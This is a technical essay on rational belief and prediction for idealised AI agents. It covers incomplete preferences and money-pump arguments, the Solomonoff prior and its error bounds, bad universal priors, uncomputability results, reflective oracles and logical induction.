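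In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) discuss how to interpret the missing probability. In their simplest example, the next bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which leaves 1/2 unassigned. A common interpretation in work on AIXI is that the sequence ends here with probability 1/2, which for an agent would mean death. Another approach is to rescale both probabilities to 1/2. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing half as ignorance. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing half between the two bits, and the probability of a 1 ranges from 1/4 to 3/4.

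To value options under ignorance, they use the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for probabilities that don't add up. In this example it gives the missing half to whichever bit is worse for the agent, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule would. The three approaches value even simple offers differently:

| Treatment of the missing half | Ticket paying 1 if the next bit is 1 | Payment of 1 for either bit |
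|---|---|---|
| The sequence may end | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Rescaled | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ignorance, valued by the worst case | 1/4 | 1 |

For an agent that adds up rewards over time, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral gives the same value as the standard formula for AIXI, in which an agent whose sequence ends earns nothing more. If the lowest reward is zero, this is because earning nothing from then on is also the worst way for the sequence to continue. For other goals, it matters whether the missing probability is read as a chance of death or as ignorance, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. If they are right that ignorance is an equally natural reading, then for some of the beliefs that Sunehag and Hutter set out to justify, a set of probabilities is at least as good a description as a single list.

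### Can a bookmaker exploit an incomplete agent?

According to a popular argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected reward will waste something it values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sets it out in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions will pay a penny to swap mushrooms for pineapple, then accept two free swaps back to mushrooms. This is a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would have left them with the same pizza and one more penny.

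Yudkowsky argues that consistent numbers appear wherever an agent avoids such waste. A hospital administrator who only wants to save as many lives as possible must spend his budget as if he put a consistent price on a life. Otherwise, he could save more people with the same money. But his options may not determine a single price. If he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his choices.

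Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have proved the general result. In a footnote, he calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and refers to Wald's theorem for the real argument. He also expects newcomers to question why anyone should buy and sell a bet at the same price. That requirement is the part of the betting argument that rules out an agent with a range.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that no theorem proves what the argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem both assume complete preferences, and neither is about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems constrain degrees of belief but not preferences. Wald's theorem is about dominated strategies, but Thornley objects that it also assumes complete preferences. The pizza example rules out cyclic preferences, but an agent can avoid those without being able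 to compare every pair of options.

An argument that targets completeness directly needs three options. Take the agent with p between 0.3 and 0.6, and give it these:

- A pays 1.05 if the next bit is 1 and 0.05 if it is 0.
- A− pays 1 if the next bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0.
- B pays nothing if the next bit is 1 and 1 if it is 0.

The agent prefers A to A−, since A always pays 0.05 more. It has no verdict between A and B, or between B and A−. So if it holds A, it may swap A for B and then B for A−. It would then end up 0.05 worse off whatever the next bit is, even if it knew from the start which swaps it would be offered.

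Thornley points out that the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it will refuse A− and keep B. It doesn't prefer A− to B, so the policy doesn't make it act against any of its preferences.

One reply is that a policy could also protect an agent with circular preferences, which would only have to refuse the swap that completes the circle. If policies are a good defence, the pizza example proves nothing either. But an agent with circular preferences has to refuse a swap it wants, while the agent with a gap only has to settle a choice on which it had no view.

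The policy also needs more careful wording when chance plays a part. Suppose an agent turns down a sure reward of 1 for a gamble, gets nothing from it, and is then offered 0.5. Taken literally, the policy forbids accepting the 0.5 because it is worse than the 1 the agent turned down, even though the only alternative is 0. The policy should compare whole plans made with the same information, not single results from before and after the agent has learned something.

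Other critics answered that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour. An agent that avoids the trap by remembering what it turned down acts like one with complete preferences. We can make this precise in the guessing game, because the rewards are given and Wald's theorem applies to any single set of plans. If no other plan, and no random mixture of plans, does better in every outcome, the agent's plan is best for some probability. An agent that swaps A for B and then stops, for example, acts as if p were below 0.475.

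But the probability that Wald's theorem supplies can change from one table to the next. For another table, the agent might settle an open choice the other way and act as if p were 0.55. Sunehag and Hutter's theorem concerns the verdicts an agent would give on every possible contract, including those that nobody will ever offer it. The agent can avoid waste on the offers it receives without all those verdicts fitting one list of probabilities.

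### Passing up a sure gain

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that probabilities should be exact, using sure gains instead of sure losses. We can adapt his example to the agent with p between 0.3 and 0.6. Someone offers it two bets, one straight after the other, and it knows in advance that both are coming:

| | Next bit is 1 | Next bit is 0 | Expected reward at p = 0.3 | Expected reward at p = 0.6 |
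|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −10 | 12 | 5.4 | −1.2 |
| Second bet | 12 | −10 | −3.4 | 3.2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Neither bet has a positive expected reward at every probability in the range, so the agent may decline the first and then the second. It then gets nothing, although accepting both would have given it 2 for certain. An agent with a single probability never declines both, because the two expected rewards add up to 2, so at least one must be positive. Elga thinks that a rational agent that cares only about the reward wouldn't decline both, and concludes that inexact probabilities can't be rational.

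The agent with an exact probability may not collect the sure gain. If its p is 0.9, it takes only the second bet and may lose 10. Elga objects that the agent with a range may follow a plan that another plan beats in every outcome, not that it earns less on average.

The obvious answer is to have the agent judge whole plans instead of single bets. Taking both bets is better than taking neither under every probability in the range, so before the first offer the agent has a verdict against declining both. The other three plans are all permissible, but if the agent declines the first bet, it must take the second.

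Elga considered answers of this kind and objected that they make the second choice depend on something irrelevant. Another agent with the same range of probabilities, but which was never offered the first bet, is allowed to decline the second bet. Our agent isn't, even though both have the same evidence and face the same possible rewards from that point on. An agent with an exact probability doesn't have to remember which bets it turned down.

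A defender can accept that the past matters here without requiring the agent to remember much. Whenever the agent settles an open choice, it can from then on ignore the probabilities that would not have justified that choice. Declining the first bet makes sense only if p is at least 12/22, or about 0.545. The agent now acts on the range from 0.545 to 0.6, where the second bet has an expected reward of at least 2, so it accepts. The same method stops the agent that swapped A for B from going on to A−. At least one probability then justifies all the agent's responses, so no other responses to the same separate offers could have earned more in every outcome.

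The agent learns nothing about the next bit by declining a bet, so the range narrows because of its commitments rather than new evidence. Each open choice it settles this way can narrow the range further. If it faces enough different offers before the next bit appears, it will act almost exactly as if it had a single probability, determined partly by its earlier arbitrary choices.

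## Do probabilistic beliefs make the guesses good, and can they be computed?

An agent can have an exact probability for every string, update by conditioning, and still guess badly. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next bit is 1 after n bits is (number of ones + 1)/(n + 2), so an agent that follows the rule is 11/12 sure of another zero after ten zeros. An agent that swaps the rule's probabilities for 0 and 1 at every step is instead 11/12 sure of a one. If the hidden program prints only zeros, this second agent guesses wrong from the second bit on and grows more confident with every mistake.

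The swapped agent satisfies every rationality axiom, because for any h its probabilities for the strings of h bits are non-negative and sum to one. We can do the same to a cleverer learner and get an agent that expects the opposite of every pattern the learner finds. An agent needs a good prior for its beliefs to produce good guesses, and the axioms don't supply one.

### Indifference needs a code

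Sunehag and Hutter get their prior from the principle of indifference. Suppose a contract pays R₁ in one outcome and R₂ in the other. An agent that is indifferent between the outcomes accepts whenever R₁ + R₂ is positive, which amounts to giving each outcome a probability of 1/2.

The trouble is deciding what the alternatives are. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, a closed box holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. One code uses a first digit to separate vegetables from fruit, and a second digit to separate the fruits. Another code gives each item its own letter. An agent that is indifferent at every choice of symbol gets these probabilities:

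| Code | Carrot | Apple | Orange | Any fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 11 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One letter each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The code affects which contracts the agent accepts. A contract that pays 2 for a fruit and costs 3 for a carrot has an expected reward of −1/2 under the first code and 1/3 under the second.

With a binary code, an item whose code word has n digits gets the weight 2^(−n), and an item with several code words gets the sum of their weights. If no code word is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most one. Indifference therefore turns a code into a prior, but it doesn't determine which code the agent should use.

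### The Solomonoff prior

Sunehag and Hutter's answer is to use the reference machine's programs, written as strings of bits, as the code words. The Solomonoff prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. This is the probability that the machine prints x first if we toss a fair coin for each bit of its program. A sequence with a 20-bit program gets a weight of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

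This code is a good choice because it has a property called dominance. For any other code that a machine can decode, there is a program i that makes the reference machine imitate the decoder. If c is a code word for some output in the other code, then i followed by c is a program for the same output. The extra bits multiply the code word's weight by 2^(−length(i)), so the Solomonoff weight of every output is at least 2^(−length(i)) times its weight under the other code. If i is 100 bits long, no output's weight is lower by more than a factor of 2^100.

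Theorists treat that factor as harmless in the long run because it is the same for all outputs, however long, but over a short run it is enormous. Dominance also sets only a lower bound on a weight, so it doesn't determine whether the carrot should get 1/2 or 1/3.

### Counting the errors

The prior is useful because it bounds the number of wrong guesses. The agent predicts each bit by a weighted majority of the programs that still fit the bits seen so far. Let w be the starting weight of the programs that print the true sequence.

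1. All the weights together start at one or less.
2. If the agent guesses wrong, at least half of the surviving weight was on the wrong bit. The new bit rules out those programs.
3. After m errors, the surviving weight is therefore at most 2^(−m).
4. The programs that print the true sequence are never ruled out, so the surviving weight is always at least w.

It follows that w ≤ 2^(−m), and so

m ≤ log₂(1/w).

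If w is 2^(−20), the agent makes at most 20 errors, however long the sequence is. With the next-bit reward, it earns at least 960 of a possible 1,000 over the first thousand bits. In the earlier example with four programs, the true output 0101 had a prior weight of 1/4, so the bound was two errors, and the agent made one.

No general argument can lower this number. If 2^20 equally weighted programs each start by outputting a different 20-bit string, each of the first 20 votes is a tie, and an unlucky agent guesses all 20 bits wrong.

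We also can't tell from the bound when the errors will come. A short program can print a million zeros and then only ones, so an agent that has guessed right 999,999 times can't tell whether it will make another error.

When a hidden process involves chance, even a predictor that knows the process will make errors. Call the expected number of these errors E. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a result that Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make E errors plus an excess that grows no faster than √E. For 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, E is 400 and the excess is at most a constant times 20.

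The bound requires w to be positive. The swapped agent gives n zeros in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1)!, which is below one in 39 million for ten zeros and tends to 0. It therefore gives probability 0 to the program printing only zeros, and no finite number of errors can change that. The Solomonoff prior gives every computable sequence positive weight, so the bound covers every sequence the guessing game allows, but only because the game's bits always come from a program.

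### Unlucky machines

The weight w depends on the reference machine. Moving to another universal machine changes the error bound only by a constant, but the constant can be as large as we like. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a universal machine with no programs of m bits or fewer. On that machine, the bound holds even if the first m guesses are all wrong.

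An agent whose actions affect what happens can do much worse, because a bad prior may stop it from ever finding out that it is wrong. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI with what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, such as "always press the left button", there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first departure. A suitable universal machine gives this environment nearly all the prior weight.

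Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the dogmatic environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments. If the agent departs from the policy, it expects an average reward of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so it keeps to the policy as long as it expects to average more than 0.01. While it does, the dogmatic environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. In a prediction task, the agent would keep to a policy that gets only every third bit right, even though the reward of 1/3 per bit is worse than it would get by tossing a coin.

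None of this can happen in the guessing game, because the agent's actions can't hide the next bit. Leike and Hutter note that even AIXI succeeds at prediction if it maximizes only the next reward. For agents that act, it helps to add deliberate exploration or the optimism that Sunehag and Hutter propose. But exploring everything can mean taking actions that the agent expects to greatly reduce its reward.

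Wald's kind of standard doesn't exclude the dogmatic agent either. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy and any rival, the policy does better than the rival in some computable environment. From the first point where the two differ, that environment gives the policy a reward of 1 forever and the rival 0.

Nobody has found a way to define a natural reference machine, so we can't yet solve the problem by requiring one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily they imitate each other, and found that no stable weighting exists. We could require the chosen machine and some standard machine to imitate each other with short programs, but then we have to choose the standard machine, and the requirement may still not exclude dogmatic machines. With the threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run an ordinary program. The standard machine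 can also imitate the dogmatic one with a short program if the favoured policy is simple, such as "always press the left button".

### Experts instead of beliefs

The halving argument uses weights, but it doesn't depend on their measuring how strongly the agent believes something. Prediction with expert advice, which Rathmanner and Hutter contrast with Bayesian learning, develops the same arithmetic without treating weights as beliefs. The predictor hears a forecast from each of several experts and tries to do nearly as well as the best one. The experts may all be wrong, and the predictor assumes nothing about where the bits come from.

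In the weighted majority algorithm of Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, the predictor follows the heavier side and then cuts the weight of each mistaken expert, for example by half. Whenever the predictor errs, at least half of the total weight gets halved, so the total falls to 3/4 of its old value or less. An expert that started with weight w and has made k errors still has w/2^k. If the predictor has made m errors,

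w/2^k ≤ (3/4)^m, so m ≤ 2.41 × (log₂(1/w) + k), approximately.

With w = 2^(−20) and an expert that errs 10 times, the predictor errs at most 72 times. If some expert is certain to make no mistakes, the predictor can drop each expert after its first mistake, and the bound is log₂(1/w) again.

So an agent can have good guarantees without treating its weights as beliefs, but the weights still match a set of beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks that exactly one expert is reliable, and that this expert's forecast is right with probability 2/3 at each bit, independently of the rest. By Bayes' rule, each wrong forecast halves an expert's weight relative to the experts who were right, and the more probable next bit is the one forecast by the experts with the larger total weight. Sunehag and Hutter could therefore attribute these beliefs to the weighted majority predictor. The beliefs would be false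 if no expert is reliable, but the bound would still hold.

Solomonoff's predictor has a guarantee of this kind too. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes universal induction as competing against every strategy a machine can carry out. A mixture that gives a hypothesis weight w gives any string at least w times the probability the hypothesis gives it. Under the logarithmic reward, the mixture therefore never falls more than log₂(1/w) bits behind the hypothesis. This holds on every sequence, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

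### Why no computer can hold these beliefs

For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always printing the bit that the predictor considers less likely. If the predictor expects each bit to repeat the last one and starts by guessing 0, the sequence is 101010…, and every guess is wrong. A program can print such a sequence by running the predictor and reversing its guesses, so the sequence is computable. Every computable predictor therefore guesses every bit of some computable sequence wrong.

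Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that the Solomonoff prior is not computable. If it were, the contrary sequence would be computable and would have some positive weight w. But each of its bits has probability at most 1/2 given the bits before it, so the first t bits have weight at most 2^(−t), which eventually falls below w.

The same argument shows that any computable prior gives some computable sequence a probability of zero, so if the agent is a program, some sequence it might face will fail the condition behind the error bound. Sunehag and Hutter's computability principle requires the agent to answer with a program, but the agent's method for choosing that program can't be computable.

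A computer can give positive weights to a shorter list of programs. It might consider only programs that print their first n bits within n² steps for every n, and stop any program that exceeds this limit. The error bound then holds for every sequence that one of these programs prints. The contrary sequence still exists, but no program on the list prints it, because computing it takes too long.

We can also ask how closely a computer can approach the full Solomonoff prior. It can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length) to its estimate of M(x) whenever another program finishes printing x. The estimate rises towards the right value and never overshoots, though the computer can't tell how far there is to go. A forecast of the next bit is harder because it is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). Both estimates keep rising, so their ratio can go from 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 at one moment to 0.31/0.62 = 0.5 at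 a later one. Leike and Hutter place each version of the prior on a scale of how far it is from being computable:

| Version of the prior | Weight of a string | Forecast of the next bits |
|---|---|---|
| All programs | Estimates rise to it | Estimates converge to it |
| All programs, with missing weight rescaled away | Estimates converge to it | Estimates converge to it |
| Only programs that print forever | Can be out of reach even as a limit | Can be out of reach even as a limit |

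When a computer's estimates converge to the right answer, it is running what Leike and Hutter call an anytime algorithm. We can stop it whenever we like and take its current answer, which will be close to the right one if it has run long enough, but we can't tell how long that is. For the version that keeps only programs that never stall, Leike and Hutter construct universal machines on which no such algorithm exists.

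*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), which calls the appeal to such procedures the "approximation reply", also points out that the forecasts can't be approached from below the way M(x) can. Another difficulty is that the guarantee applies only to the limit, so an agent that has to guess by a deadline doesn't have it. Suppose the agent runs the anytime algorithm for a million steps before the first guess, two million before the second, and so on. It is then a computable predictor, so there is a computable sequence on which all its guesses are wrong.

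### An oracle that can toss a coin

Making the agent more powerful doesn't eliminate the contrary sequence. With an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program halts, the agent can compute Solomonoff's forecasts exactly. But a hidden machine with the same oracle can also compute them and print the opposite of each predicted bit. Kusum notes that this pattern repeats at each level, because the best predictor for machines with a given deterministic oracle always needs a stronger oracle.

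Reflective oracles avoid this by answering some questions at random. A machine can query the oracle about whether another machine, which may use the same oracle, prints a 1 with probability greater than p. Suppose a machine queries whether it will itself print a 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then prints a 0 if the answer is "yes" and a 1 if the answer is "no". Either fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the machine prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the borderline case where the rules allow a random answer. A forecast of 1/2 is then correct, even though the machine was built to make every forecast wrong.

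The machines that use a reflective oracle therefore include a predictor that dominates all of them. Some reflective oracles have an anytime algorithm, so a computer with a source of random bits can approximate the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this better than anything proved for AIXI, but add that the theory still assumes agents with unlimited computing power.

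Kusum uses the dominance of this predictor to study sequences in which only some bits follow a rule. Suppose every even bit copies the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. People would soon learn to predict the even bits. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that the Solomonoff prior can fail to learn this, because no program prints the whole sequence and some of the prior's weight is on programs that stall. If the predictor's probabilities are rescaled to make up for the missing weight, it does learn any computable rule that fixes some of the bits.

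Kusum proves that, for the reflective predictor, this success extends to rules that give only probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter had doubted that it would. If a rule keeps the chance of a 1 between two computable limits at certain positions, the predictor's forecasts there approach that range with probability one, whatever produces the other bits. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis belongs to the class that the predictor dominates, so its forecasts can't stay better than the predictor's for long.

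### A market in mathematical claims

Even an agent with a short list of programs has to know what they print, and probability theory assumes that it does. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from mathematics alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A coherent agent must then be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this example in *Logical Induction* to argue for a weaker standard that a computer can meet.

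"Logical Induction" treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim is worth $1 if the claim is true, and the agent must buy or sell at its current price. Each day, a slow proof-checker publishes more theorems and the agent revises its prices. Traders look for mistakes, but each day's trading plan must be computable in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the number of days so far). A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains do not. The agent is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

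Suppose the agent keeps pricing "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5, and its profit then grows by 50 cents a day forever, so a logical inductor can't keep that price. Traders can also profit from claims that are never settled. If the proof-checker shows that at least one of two claims is true, a trader who buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays $5 for shares worth at least $10.

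This is a Dutch book argument with a limit on the bookmaker's computing time and on how much he may risk. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the standard and prove that its prices have many of the properties we want from beliefs:

- The price of every claim converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability.
- If an efficient program lists an endless series of theorems, the agent learns to price each one near $1 by the day it is listed, even if the proof would take far longer.
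- If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, the agent learns to give "this digit is a 7" a price of about 10 cents.

If the claims concern an unknown string of bits, the limiting prices also dominate the Solomonoff prior M, meaning that for some constant C above zero, the limiting price of every string x is more than C × M(x). The halving argument then bounds the errors of an agent that guesses by these prices. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls logical induction an early attempt at a version of Solomonoff induction that covers mathematical uncertainty.

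Like Solomonoff's forecasts, the limiting prices aren't computable. A computer can calculate only the prices on a particular day, and these may be incoherent. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the price on day 17 is 12 cents for "A and B" but 1 cent for B alone. A bookmaker could sell the agent a share in "A and B" and buy a share in B from it, for a sure profit of at least 11 cents. By Sunehag and Hutter's axioms, this agent isn't rational. The weaker standard requires only that nobody with limited computing time can make unlimited profits from such mistakes.

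The equivalent of the contrary sequence here is a claim that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more would always win. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader who switches from buying to selling does nothing at some price in between. For a series of such claims, the prices settle near 50 cents. The agent can still be wrong each time if it has to name "true" or "false", but it isn't confident in those answers, and a trader gains almost nothing from it.

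The agent loses any numerical guarantee. If we set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day and restore them on the 24th, it still counts as a logical inductor, because the standard concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has poor convergence bounds. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task will need.

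Logical induction also doesn't specify how an agent should act or what it should think about next. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended action with an estimate of the reward for taking it. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose high estimates prove reliable. Such an agent can bet on remote digits of pi without knowing them, but it has no deadline for testing any particular hypothesis.
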